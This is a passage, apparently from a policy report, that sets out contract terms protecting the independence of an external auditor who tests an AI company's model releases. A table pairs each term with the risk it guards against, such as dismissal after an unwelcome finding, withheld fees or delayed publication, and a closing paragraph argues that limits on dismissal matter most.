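| Length | Five years, with no renewal; the next auditor joins for the last two release tests | Leniency in the hope of reappointment, and a successor who starts from nothing |
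| Dismissal | Only for causes listed in the contract, with the independent board committee's approval; both sides can publish their reasons | Replacing an auditor after a bad finding |
| Fees | Fixed each year and paid in advance to an independent account; the company pays for computing power separately | Withholding money during a dispute, or testing less to save on computing |
| Other business | No consulting for the company; the auditor publishes its fee and the client's share of its income | Auditing its own advice, and hidden dependence |
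| People | Staff inside the company change every year, a few at a time; no shares in the company, and no job there for 12 months after leaving the audit | Familiarity and divided loyalty |
| Publication | The auditor publishes on an agreed date; the company can redact secrets but can't change or block a conclusion | Delay until a new version is out |
| Bad results | The company can't reduce access or computing power while a finding is open | Retaliation that looks like a technical problem |
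| Handover | The next auditor receives the private test questions, reference samples, snapshots and open findings | Losing the evidence needed to compare versions |

The limit on dismissal is probably the most important of these. A five-year term gives little protection if the company can end it with a month's notice, and an auditor who fears dismissal may not use the right to publish. Companies may object that they could be stuck with an incompetent auditor, so the listed causes for dismissal should include repeatedly missed deadlines, leaked secrets and serious errors that a second auditor has confirmed. They should not include disagreement over a finding.
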